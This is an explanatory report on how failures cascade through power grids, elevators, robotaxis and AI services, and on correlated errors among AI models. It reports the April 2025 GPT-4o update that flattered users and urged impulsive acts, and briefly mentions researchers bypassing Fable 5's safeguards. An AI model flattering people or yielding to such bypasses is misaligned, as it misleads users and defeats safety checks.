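The blackout of November 9, 1965, began with a relay, an automatic switch that disconnects a power line carrying too much current. Engineers had set the relay's limit, at a hydroelectric station in Ontario, below the loads that later became normal. Just after 5 p.m. it disconnected one of five lines toward Toronto, though nothing was wrong with the line. The other four took over its load and disconnected within seconds. The power surged into New York State instead, and within minutes most of the northeastern United States was dark.

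In 2003 the people in charge had more time to act but didn't know they needed to. Shortly after 2 p.m. on August 14, a programming error silenced the control-room alarms at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. Over the next hour and a half, three of its high-voltage lines sagged as they heated up, touched overgrown trees and disconnected. Other lines then overloaded. The failure spread beyond Ohio a little after 4 p.m., and most of the remaining damage happened within a few minutes.

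| | November 1965 | August 2003 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Northeastern US and Ontario | Northeastern and midwestern US, Ontario | Mainland Spain and Portugal |
| Main cause | A relay set too low | Lines touching trees while the alarms were out | Voltage that rose too high |
| People affected | About 30 million | About 50 million | More than 50 million |
| Duration | Up to 13 hours | Up to four days in parts of the US | About 12 hours in Portugal, 15 in Spain |
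| Some of the industries hit | Subways, railroads, offices | Waterworks, car factories, airlines | Railways, telephone companies, shops |

The last row could be much longer, since hardly any business works normally without electricity. Industries differ more in how easily they can restart than in whether they stop. An office might lose an afternoon's work, but during the 2003 blackout metal solidified in a furnace at a Ford casting plant in Ohio, and the plant couldn't simply switch the furnace back on.

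In all three blackouts, much of the equipment that disconnected did so to avoid damage. When a line disconnects, its load moves to other lines, which may then have to disconnect too. A precaution that makes sense for one piece of equipment can therefore bring down the whole system.

### How Spain and Portugal lost power in under a minute

High voltage had never caused a blackout in Europe before April 28, 2025, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). ENTSO-E is the association of the companies that run Europe's high-voltage networks. Experts from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout hadn't affected, led the 49-member panel.

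Reactive power flows back and forth in an alternating-current network without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Long lines supply reactive power when they carry little current, which tends to raise the voltage.

Spain's voltage began to vary noticeably at 10:30 that morning. Around noon, power flows started to swing back and forth across the network. The French and Spanish operators used an agreed procedure to stop the swings, which worked but left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose. Coils called shunt reactors could lower it, but operators had disconnected some of them while the voltage was low during the swings, and reconnecting them by hand took time. At 12:32 only about 58 percent of the reactor capacity was in use.

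The collapse then went as follows:

1. At 12:32:57 a transformer disconnected in Granada, taking with it 355 megawatts of wind and solar power. The plants behind it had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further.
2. At 12:33:16 high voltage disconnected 727 megawatts of solar power in Badajoz.
3. A second later another 928 megawatts of wind and solar power disconnected in five provinces. Each loss pushed the voltage higher for the plants that remained.
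4. At 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal, now short of generation, fell out of step with the rest of Europe's grid.
5. At 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected, and the whole system collapsed within seconds.

The first three steps removed 2,010 megawatts, roughly the output of two nuclear reactors. A large grid can normally survive a loss of that size, but here the loss also raised the voltage, which caused more losses.

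Spanish rules allowed the voltage to rise close to the level at which some plants disconnected. Spain allowed up to 435,000 volts on its 400,000-volt network, while Portugal allowed 420,000. A plant set to disconnect at 110 percent of normal voltage, or 440,000 volts, therefore had a margin of only 5,000 volts in Spain, compared with 20,000 in Portugal. Many plants also had protection settings that broke the requirements or didn't suit the network's needs.

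Plants that could have steadied the voltage did too little. Many wind and solar plants kept a fixed ratio between their useful output and their reactive power, so they didn't adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed. Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules expected, without penalty.

The grid's last automatic defense was designed for power shortages, not high voltage. When generators fail, it disconnects some customers so that demand falls to match supply. This also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

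The high voltage that blacked out two countries did not count as a violation on the official scale for grid incidents. A Spanish-language blog post, *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), reproduces a section of the full report, which found that Spain's voltage was more than 10 percent too high for 16 seconds. The scale counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds.

Some details remain uncertain. The trade publication Digital Substation notes that the network had too few instruments for recording fast changes, so investigators couldn't fully reconstruct the swings in the last minutes. But ENTSO-E concluded that the technology for preventing a similar blackout already exists. Both sides of the argument about where hazards begin can find support here. Individual plants had unsuitable settings, but no plant owner could see what would happen if hundreds of plants disconnected together.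 (Rules for the reliability of a whole grid belong to the history of electrical regulation.)

### Trains, telephones and elevators

Electric trains stopped wherever they were. The Sun (Malaysia) describes people stranded on trains across both countries, and Spain's government estimated that about 35,000 passengers needed help.

Telephones failed more gradually, because many mobile phone masts have batteries. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, saw Portugal's internet traffic drop by about half almost at once. Within five hours, traffic was about 90 percent below its level a week earlier. The further drop probably came partly from masts and home devices running out of battery power. The blackout lasted much longer than a two-hour backup could cover.

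Hospitals mostly kept their essential equipment running on generators and postponed routine work. Most power stations can't start without electricity, so grid operators used a few that could start alone and extended the supply from there. France and Morocco also sent power to Spain. Some of the first attempts failed, according to the trade publication Power Peak Digest, but the Portuguese network was running again by 00:22 and the Spanish one by 4:00 the next morning.

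Emergency crews in the Madrid region went out 286 times to free people from elevators. An electric elevator's brake needs current to stay open, so when the power fails, springs close it and the car stops. The passengers don't fall, but they may be stuck between floors.

Electric elevators have trapped passengers for as long as people have used them. For Elevator World's *Elevator Entrapments in the United States*, Lee Gray found more than 80 newspaper reports of trapped passengers from 1880 to 1930. Only one mentioned injuries, and fewer than half gave a cause, usually a power failure or a blown fuse. Of the 51 entrapments for which Gray lists a duration, 30 lasted an hour or less and seven lasted more than three hours. The longest lasted 22 hours, in 1906, when a housekeeper alone in a Philadelphia house had no way to call for help from its elevator. Newspapers probably ignored many short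 stoppages, so the typical wait may have been less than an hour.

When a blown fuse traps people in the elevators of one building, a janitor with a stepladder may be able to get them out. But a blackout traps people in elevators all over a city, and they all need the same rescue crews.

### When New York's elevator operators stopped work

Elevators can also stop while the power is on. In 1945 most elevators in New York's office buildings still needed an operator, and on September 24 the operators went on strike. They wanted the buildings' owners to accept a contract recommended by a panel of the War Labor Board, a federal agency.

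Timaru Herald's *Liftmen Strike* (1945), a news report cabled to New Zealand, reported 11,000 strikers in 975 Manhattan office buildings and disruption in at least 1,575 buildings. Thousands of people climbed the stairs, some of them in the 102-story Empire State Building. By the next day the strike had spread to 2,000 buildings, according to Timaru Herald's *Commercial Life Paralysed* (1945). The historian Joshua Freeman's *Working Class New York* (2021) gives a total of 15,000 strikers, including porters, doormen and maintenance workers. More than 1.5 million people missed work that week, by Freeman's estimate, and mail deliveries stopped.

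The garment industry, the city's largest, closed almost completely, leaving about 250,000 workers idle. Most worked in tall buildings, but they stayed out only partly because of the stairs. They also followed what Freeman calls "an unwritten law" against crossing another union's picket line. Parziale (2021) argues that this solidarity gave the strikers much of their power. The number of idle workers therefore overstates how much the industry physically depended on elevators, since many would have refused to cross the picket line even to work on the ground floor.

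The owners' backup was to hire other operators. When an insurance company tried this, a striker named Evelyn Wensel slapped and punched her replacement and became the first person arrested in the strike. Replacing thousands of operators against such resistance was impractical. After five days Governor Thomas Dewey persuaded both sides to accept an arbitrator, whose terms favored the strikers. *Lift Strike Ends* (Evening Post, 1945) reported that work would resume on Monday.

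Estimates of the cost differ, partly because people have confused two of them. Freeman reports a loss to the economy of about $100 million and a fall in federal tax collections of $8 million a day. *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, a radio story for NPR (Henn, 2015), gives the $100 million as lost taxes. But five working days at $8 million a day comes to $40 million, and the government probably collected much of that later. In *Lift Workers' Strike* (Timaru Herald, 1945), Mayor Fiorello La Guardia puts the cost to employers and workers at "millions of dollars," which is too vague to compare with the other estimates.

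An estimate of $100 million looks high even as a loss to the whole economy. It comes to about $13 a day for each of 1.5 million people over five days, close to what an average American worker then produced in a day. The estimate is therefore reasonable only if almost nobody did useful work at home or caught up the following week.

### Did the strike bring in automatic elevators?

The dates don't fit the popular story of the elevator very well. In that story, automatic elevators existed by 1900 but frightened passengers, so operators kept their jobs until the strike made building owners demand a change. Henn tells it this way and draws a lesson for self-driving cars.

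Manufacturers were trying to replace operators two decades before the strike. Gray's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* describes a system that Otis engineers completed in early 1925. Earlier push-button elevators answered one call at a time, but this one stored several calls and picked up everyone going the same way. Otis promoted it as a way to save on wages. In 1927 the company estimated that running two elevators day and night took four operators, who cost about $4,000 a year.

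The elevator without an operator required passengers to open and close the doors themselves and was generally unsuitable for busy buildings. Another version for busy offices had powered doors but kept an operator to close them. Owners of office towers therefore had a practical reason to keep their operators, whether or not passengers were nervous.

Operatorless elevators suited to busy offices arrived around 1950. According to Otis' *Our history*, the first high-speed elevators without operators were installed that year in an 11-story oil company building in Dallas, a city the New York strike hadn't affected. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* dates the modern operatorless elevator to about 1953. Otis claimed that its new system was the first to make self-service practical in busy offices, and Time's *Goods & Services* reported that it cost only 2.5 percent more to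 install than elevators with operators. An owner who could stop paying operators' wages would soon recover the difference.

Employment figures also point to the 1950s. According to a union president quoted in Realtime1960s (1963), New York had 35,000 elevator operators in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963. A large workforce was therefore still running the city's elevators five years after the strike, and most of the jobs disappeared after the new equipment went on sale. Miller (2026) used to tell the popular story, but in *The 25-Year Elevator Gap* now attributes the change to four ordinary forces, not the strike.

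The strike may still have made some owners more eager to buy automatic elevators. A walkout by operators could not stop these elevators, but they needed electricity as much as ever, and passengers stuck in a blackout no longer had an operator with them.

### How a power failure reaches a hospital

A hospital with a good generator can still suffer in a blackout if its water comes from electric pumps. Engineers can estimate such indirect losses with the inoperability input-output model, which Yacov Haimes and Pu Jiang developed in 2001 from the economist Wassily Leontief's work on how industries buy from one another. Inoperability is the share of normal function that a system has lost, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). For each system *i*,

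*qᵢ* = *cᵢ* + Σ *aᵢⱼqⱼ*

Here *qᵢ* is system *i*'s total inoperability, and *cᵢ* is the part caused by direct damage. The rest comes from other systems, where *qⱼ* is the inoperability of system *j* and *aᵢⱼ* is the share of it that passes to system *i*.

In an illustrative example, a storm cuts a region's power supply by 50 percent. The waterworks loses 0.6 percent of its output for each percent of power lost, so the water supply falls by 0.6 × 50 = 30 percent. The hospital loses 0.3 percent of its capacity for each percent of power lost and 0.4 percent for each percent of water lost, so its capacity falls by 15 + 12 = 27 percent.

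Suppose the hospital buys a generator that reduces its dependence on outside power from 0.3 to 0.05. Its direct loss falls from 15 percent to 2.5 percent, but it still loses 12 percent through the water supply, or 14.5 percent altogether. The generator has removed less than half of the total loss. The table adds a case in which the waterworks buys a generator that cuts its own dependence on power from 0.6 to 0.1:

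| Who has a generator | Water supply lost | Hospital function lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30% | 27% |
| Hospital only | 30% | 14.5% |
| Waterworks only | 5% | 17% |
| Both | 5% | 4.5% |

When the waterworks buys a generator, a hospital that already has one gains another 10 percentage points, and so might every other hospital in the region. The waterworks may not count those benefits when deciding whether to buy one. In 2003, Cleveland's electric water pumps stopped, and many of them had no backup power.

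Losses can also feed back to their source. If the power stations need cooling water, and their output falls by 0.2 times any percentage loss of water, the first power failure reduces their output further. The power loss then settles at 50 ÷ (1 − 0.2 × 0.6), or about 57 percent, and the hospital without a generator loses about 31 percent instead of 27.

The model is better at showing indirect dependence than at predicting a particular blackout. It assumes that doubling a power loss doubles its effects, and this simple version leaves out time. A telephone mast with a battery works normally for a few hours and then stops completely. If a hospital has lost 27 percent of its function, the percentage doesn't show whether it has closed some clinics or lost its operating rooms.

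### How far real cascades spread

*The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures* (van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011) examined news reports of real incidents and found that cascades were fairly common but most stopped quickly. A model like this can connect any number of systems, which makes it easy to imagine a small failure spreading through a whole economy, but the real cascades followed a small number of paths, nearly all from energy or telecommunications to something else. Failures seldom returned to the system where they started, as they do in the cooling-water example.

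The researchers, including the infrastructure specialist Eric Luiijf, thought these findings weakened the case for more intrusive government oversight. That may go too far, because journalists are likely to miss a waterworks that nearly failed, and a cascade that stops after one step can still do great harm if the first step affects 50 million people. The study also predates the wide use of cloud computing and AI services, so it can't show whether these have become another common starting point for cascades.

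Still, the findings are a good reason to doubt any scenario in which failures cascade without end. People usually notice when something stops, and many have a generator, a manual procedure or another supplier. A cascade is more likely to continue when the fallback depends on the same supply.

### The robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's driverless taxis began stopping at intersections and in traffic lanes.

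Waymo's robotaxis had their own batteries and were designed to treat intersections with dark signals as four-way stops. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), they handled 7,000 dark signals successfully. But when a car's software was uncertain, it sometimes requested confirmation from a remote employee, and so many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed. The outage also knocked out mobile phone networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out, and a robotaxi that loses contact can't get remote help.

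Such a backup can fail quickly, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 cars each need help once every five hours, which makes 200 requests an hour. Four employees who can each answer 60 an hour can keep up. If a blackout makes every car ask twice an hour, 1,000 requests arrive in the first 30 minutes and the staff answer 120. The other 880 cars have to wait, the last of them for about three hours and 40 minutes. Waymo could have used real numbers to show how well it had prepared, but it declined to tell the city how many cars it has for each remote employee.

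SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, summarized a public hearing on the case in March 2026 and put the number of stalled robotaxis at more than 1,500. Fortune had reported that Waymo operated hundreds of cars in the city, so this total may count some cars more than once. In at least 63 cases, someone had to go and retrieve the car. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The blackout therefore hindered the people dealing with its cause, though there is no evidence that this made it last longer.

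When a single self-driving car can't interpret a situation, stopping is often the safest response, just as it is safest for an elevator's brake to close when the power fails. But a stopped car can block an ambulance, whereas an elevator stops inside its own shaft. The danger grows when a whole fleet runs the same software and encounters the same problem on the same evening. Human drivers also had to cope with dark intersections, but they didn't all need permission from one control room to proceed.

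Waymo suspended its service a little after 7 p.m. and resumed it on Sunday afternoon, according to Mission Local (2025). It later changed the driving software, trained more of its emergency hotline staff and began ranking requests by urgency. These changes should help, but city officials still wanted to know when Waymo would have enough people to answer during the next emergency.

### When AI services stop

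The Waymo cars needed help because the city around them had lost power. AI services can also fail on their own or because of a supplier that most of their customers have never heard of:

| Date | Where the fault was | Approximate duration | Who lost service |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 10, 2025 | OpenAI | More than 10 hours | Many users of ChatGPT and of products built on OpenAI's models |
| October 20, 2025 | Amazon's cloud service | 15 hours | The AI search engine Perplexity, banks, payment apps and games |
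| November 18, 2025 | Cloudflare | 3 hours for most users, 6 in all | ChatGPT, Claude, the social network X and many other websites |

OpenAI traced its outage to a routine software update that cut many of its servers off from the network. Some requests still got through. A partial failure like this can be harder to deal with than a blackout, because a hospital's software, for example, may keep sending requests to a model when only some get a response.

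An oversized configuration file caused the Cloudflare outage. OpenAI and Anthropic compete and train their own models, but both relied on Cloudflare to protect their websites from attack. Somebody who switched from ChatGPT to Claude that morning might have found both unavailable. A business whose own software reached the models by another route may have had no trouble, so whether a second supplier works as a backup can depend on how the customer connects to it.

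Nobody has published figures on each industry's losses from these outages. The losses were probably small compared with those from a blackout, because most people who use AI at work use it for only a small part of their time and can do the same tasks without it. Outages will do more harm if businesses stop keeping staff who can do those tasks without AI.

### What customers lost when the government restricted Fable 5

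A government order, not broken equipment, caused the longest interruption so far. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organizations for defending computer systems. Three days later, the American government barred foreign nationals from using either version, even inside the United States.

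The immediate reason was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software. The government considered this a threat to national security. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that, arguing that other companies' models could find the same weaknesses. Anthropic had an interest in keeping its product on sale, and the government did not publish its evidence.

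The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic suspended both models for all customers because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and that users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m., so customers had less than five hours to prepare.

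A spare data center would not have helped, because the order covered the model wherever it ran. A different model was a good backup, and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. A software company that had moved its coding work to Fable could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which already handled requests that Fable's safeguards had blocked. The organizations using Mythos lost more, because Anthropic considered it better than any other model at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Some American organizations got Mythos back after the government approved their access on June 26, while others waited longer.

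New York had done something similar in 1889, when it cut down dangerous lighting wires and left people with gas lamps and candles. In both cases the authorities interrupted a service they thought was unsafe, and users went back to what they had used before.

The government lifted the restrictions on June 30. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, more than 18 days after it had disappeared. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for those services to restore it. Anthropic had also added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but stopped harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so companies that had built products on Fable needed to test them again.

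Most customers had used Fable for only three days before they lost it, so few could have reorganized their work around it. Their quick return to older models is weak evidence of what would happen if a government withdrew a model that hospitals and banks had relied on for a year.

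## Do products built on the same AI model fail together?

An accuracy score can't show whether two hiring programs wrongly reject the same candidates, so researchers compare the programs' decisions person by person.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments, public test scores and competing commercial systems, and much less comes from hospitals and banks whose products run on the same model.

### Counting the people whom every system fails

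Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure the overlap. A person experiences systemic failure if every system they deal with gives them a bad result. The measure compares how often this happens with how often it would happen if each system failed people independently:

Overlap ratio = share of people whom all systems fail ÷ (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *fₖ*)

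Here *f*₁ is the share of people whom the first system fails, *f*₂ the share whom the second fails, and so on for all *k* systems. A ratio of 1 means the failures overlap no more than they would by chance.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to three employers, and each employer rejects 20 percent of them. If the decisions are independent, all three reject 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent of the applicants, or 8 people. If the employers use identical programs, all three reject the same 200 people, 25 times as many. Each employer rejects 200 people in both cases, so it couldn't detect the difference from its own records.

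Ratios from different tests are hard to compare, because the highest possible ratio depends on how often the systems fail. Three identical systems that each fail 2 percent of people have a ratio of 2,500, though they harm far fewer people than the employers in the example. A systemic failure also isn't always an injustice, since every law firm should turn down an applicant who hasn't passed the bar exam.

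### Sharing data and sharing models

Bommasani and colleagues expected systems with common components to fail the same people more often. They first tested this with shared data. They trained simple programs on records from a large American census survey to predict whether people had a job, whether they had health insurance and how their income compared with the poverty line. In one version all the programs learned from the same people's records, and in the other each learned from different people's records.

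Sharing records generally made the programs fail the same individuals more often but hardly changed their average error rates. The effect varied and sometimes disappeared. It was much clearer for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that only compared error rates by race could miss most of it.

Tests have given mixed results on whether programs that share a foundation model are more likely to fail together. In one test, programs had to judge whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Some used CLIP, a foundation model trained on a huge collection of images and captions, while others learned from the celebrity photographs alone. Errors overlapped most among the programs that didn't use CLIP. The researchers, who had not expected this, suggested that these programs had all picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's broader training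 had kept the others from doing so.

How the researchers adapted the foundation model also mattered. Some programs kept the model unchanged and added a small trained layer on top (probing), while others adjusted all the model's weights (fine-tuning). Probing consistently produced more overlap, both with photographs and with text. But a third method, which left 99.92 percent of a text model's weights unchanged, produced about as little overlap as full fine-tuning. A company therefore can't predict how much its product's failures will overlap with others' from the number of weights it changed. None of these tests covered products that adapt a model only through written instructions, as Epic's software for answering patients does.

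### How often competing products fail the same cases

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) examined nine commercial systems that customers were already using, from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. Three recognized emotions in faces, three recognized spoken commands, and three judged whether a piece of text was positive or negative. For each year from 2020 to 2022, the team had the systems' answers on 11 sets of examples.

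The table shows four of the sets. The third column multiplies the three error rates, as in the example of the employers:

| Examples | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3 |
| Faces | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4 |
| Spoken digits | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
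| Chinese takeaway reviews | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |

On all 11 sets, the three systems were wrong together more often than independent systems would have been, and they were also right together more often.

Some of this overlap probably comes from the examples. Any system could fail on a muffled recording, and three systems that read a negative review correctly will all appear to fail if someone has labeled it positive. Toups and colleagues reply that difficulty depends on who is judging, and they easily labeled a sample of the faces that every system got wrong. But the ratios can't show how much of the overlap comes from shared components. In Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), Toups explains that the team knew nothing about the training data or models behind the products.

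Improving a product did little to help the people its competitors also failed. When a system became more accurate, only 10 percent of the mistakes it corrected were on examples that both competitors also got wrong, though these made up 27 percent of the mistakes it could have corrected. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system corrected 303 mistakes on the takeaway reviews, and at least one competitor had already been right about each of them.

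### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

These products were older and more specialized than the language models that companies now build on. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared language models using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both had got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer:

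| | Helm leaderboard | Hugging Face leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, if models guessed at random | 33% | 12.7% |
| Same wrong answer, observed average | 60% | 42.3% |

The chance rates depend on how many wrong answers each question has. A question on Helm has three wrong answers, so two models that each pick one at random will match a third of the time. Most questions on Hugging Face have nine wrong answers, which makes a match less likely.

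But models don't guess at random, and some wrong answers are usually more plausible than others. Suppose one of three wrong answers attracts 70 percent of the models that err and the other two attract 15 percent each. When two unrelated models both err, they would then give the same wrong answer 0.70² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 53.5 percent of the time. An average of 60 percent is therefore less striking than a comparison with 33 percent suggests, although it still means that a second model often makes the same mistake as the first.

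More accurate models overlapped more, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, the study's estimates imply 60 percent agreement between two models of average accuracy from different companies. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate, which puts them ahead of roughly five models in six, agreement rises to about 74 percent. Coming from the same company adds only 2 points. On Hugging Face, a common origin mattered more. Sharing a developer added 6.6 points and sharing a basic design added 7.6, while a one standard deviation gain in both models' accuracy added about 5.

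Kim and colleagues think models are converging as they improve, and cite research in which different models represented information in similar ways. Strong models may also share mistakes for a simpler reason. They have stopped making easy mistakes, so more of their remaining ones are on questions with an especially tempting wrong answer. If the answer key is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer will also count as sharing a mistake. The researchers acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for differences in difficulty, or for some wrong answers being closer to the truth than others.

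A Google model and a model from the software company Writer were both wrong on about 22 percent of the Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were directly related, so the overlap would have surprised a careful buyer. A firm that used one to check the other would have caught almost none of these mistakes.

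### When one AI model grades another

Developers often use one language model to grade others, because human graders are slow and expensive. Mistakes that the judge shares with the models it grades distort the results. A judge that has the wrong answer to a question marks other models right when they give the same answer and marks a better model wrong for giving the correct one. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

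Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the errors of ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. The ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula for *n* equally correlated judges gives the same result:

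Equivalent independent judges = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

With 100 judges the figure would be only 4.6, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 4.8. In up to 28 percent of the comparisons between AI systems, one system was significantly better only when the analysis ignored shared errors.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models also shared errors with decision models, a different kind of AI judge. Using a vendor's more expensive judge didn't remove the overlap. The paper doesn't establish the cause. The judges might have learned from similar data, or the human graders might have followed unwritten conventions. In the second case, some of the judges' "errors" would be reasonable readings of vague instructions.

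Agreement between AI systems can therefore be falsely reassuring. *Scaling Sameness*, by the Australian research organization Gradient Institute, advises treating a unanimous answer to an ambiguous question as a possible warning sign.

### What the overlap does to job applicants

Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated firms filling the same kind of job, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants on its list.

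If 20 firms all used the same model, they would interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75 percent would get no interview. When each firm picked one of the language models at random, around 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms ranked applicants at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interview would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. Using different models therefore left far fewer applicants without an interview, but the models' rankings were still far from independent. Some of this overlap is desirable, because an unqualified applicant ought to do badly everywhere.

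The results were different when each firm had one vacancy and kept making offers until somebody accepted. The number of jobs was then fixed, the situation Hedden and Raghavan have in mind when they doubt that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. Applicants who got a job were more likely to get one they wanted if all the firms used the same model, because a highly ranked applicant received many offers and could choose among them. But sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant only about twice as likely to find a job when firms shared a model, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

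In the simulations with language models, firms hired the weakest applicants when they all used one randomly chosen model. They hired the best applicants when each used a recent model from a different company, even though recent models overlapped more than randomly chosen ones did. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of hiring, too, enough accuracy can make up for lost independence.

### Have investment funds become more alike?

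The simulations leave open whether real organizations make more similar decisions as AI spreads. Investment funds are a good place to look, because large American investment managers must report their shareholdings every quarter. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, collected 99.5 million reported holdings from 10,957 managers. Their main comparison covers managers with at least $500 million:

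| | Mid-2013 to September 2016 | October 2016 to December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of two portfolios (0 = nothing in common, 1 = same proportions) | 0.089 | 0.100 |
| Overlap in the ten largest holdings | 37.7% | 51.9% |

The researchers chose late 2016 as the dividing line because asset managers were then starting to use a newer generation of AI. The similarity rose to 0.131 during the Covid-19 crisis in 2020.

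Portfolios did become more alike, but AI may not be the reason. Index funds were growing in the same years, and a few technology companies came to make up a large part of the stock market, so many managers would have ended up with the same shares anyway. Meng and Chen used several statistical checks to allow for this, and call their evidence about causes "suggestive." They tracked the spread of AI partly by counting how often company filings mentioned it, which may reflect how fashionable AI was as well as how much it was used. The comparison ends a month after the release of ChatGPT, so it can't show what happens when funds rely on the same language model.

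The paper's most alarming numbers come from a theory in which AI traders respond to similar signals, their trades move prices, and the new prices influence their next predictions. If each round adds a fraction *r* of the previous round's loss, the total loss is 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) times the original one. Meng and Chen estimate that *r* is between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes the worst losses 18 to 54 percent larger. The estimate depends on assumptions about how many institutions use AI and how similar their signals are, and no observed crash has confirmed it.

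The same applies to the paper's minute-by-minute accounts of market crashes. The researchers didn't have the detailed trading records, so the model produced the figure of an 8.5 percent fall in Japanese shares within 15 minutes during the crash of August 2024.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A bad update can be harder to notice than an outage because the service keeps running but gives worse advice. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version was too agreeable. It flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on April 28.

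About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though the company doesn't say how many received the update. A nurse and a stockbroker who asked for advice that weekend could both have got a more flattering answer than they would have the week before. They hadn't changed anything themselves, and using the product more carefully wouldn't have prevented it.

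The incident is weaker evidence about products that other companies build. OpenAI describes the update as a change to ChatGPT, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes ChatGPT's model as a custom version of GPT-4o that had already had five major updates since its launch. Companies that reached GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer interface may not have received the flattering version. The update therefore shows how quickly one supplier's mistake can reach people in every industry through one popular product, but it does not show that many downstream products failed together.

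### Who was exposed when LiteLLM was compromised

The compromise of LiteLLM in March 2026 reached many separate products. LiteLLM is free software that connects a company's programs to AI models from different suppliers. On March 24, attackers published two versions that stole passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them. The attack did not involve the models, and a company that used LiteLLM to keep several suppliers available was as exposed as one that used it for a single model.

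According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), companies could have received the malicious code if they installed the newest version that day or used other software that installed LiteLLM automatically. Customers who used LiteLLM's own cloud service or its official ready-made package, or who stayed on an earlier version, were safe.

Many companies in the second group may not have known that they used LiteLLM. *LiteLLM Hack*, by FutureSearch, the company that reported the compromise, found 2,337 publicly available software packages that relied on LiteLLM directly. Of these, 2,054 (88 percent) would have accepted a malicious version. The count leaves out packages that relied on LiteLLM through another package, so the exposure was wider.

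Both malicious versions appeared on PyPI, the public index from which programmers download software written in the Python language. The accounts differ on how long they stayed there:

| Source | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | No figure |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |

The last row comes from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). The download counts seem to differ mostly because the sources disagree about the length of time, since both counts work out to roughly 800 to 1,000 downloads a minute.

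Downloads are a poor guide to the number of victims, because one company's automatic systems may download the same software many times a day. The security firm CloudSEK estimated that about 2,500 organizations were affected, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). CloudSEK cautioned that the figure came from its reconstruction of who was exposed and that others needed to verify it.

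Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, did confirm to Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so the compromise of one free tool affected a supplier shared by three competing AI developers.

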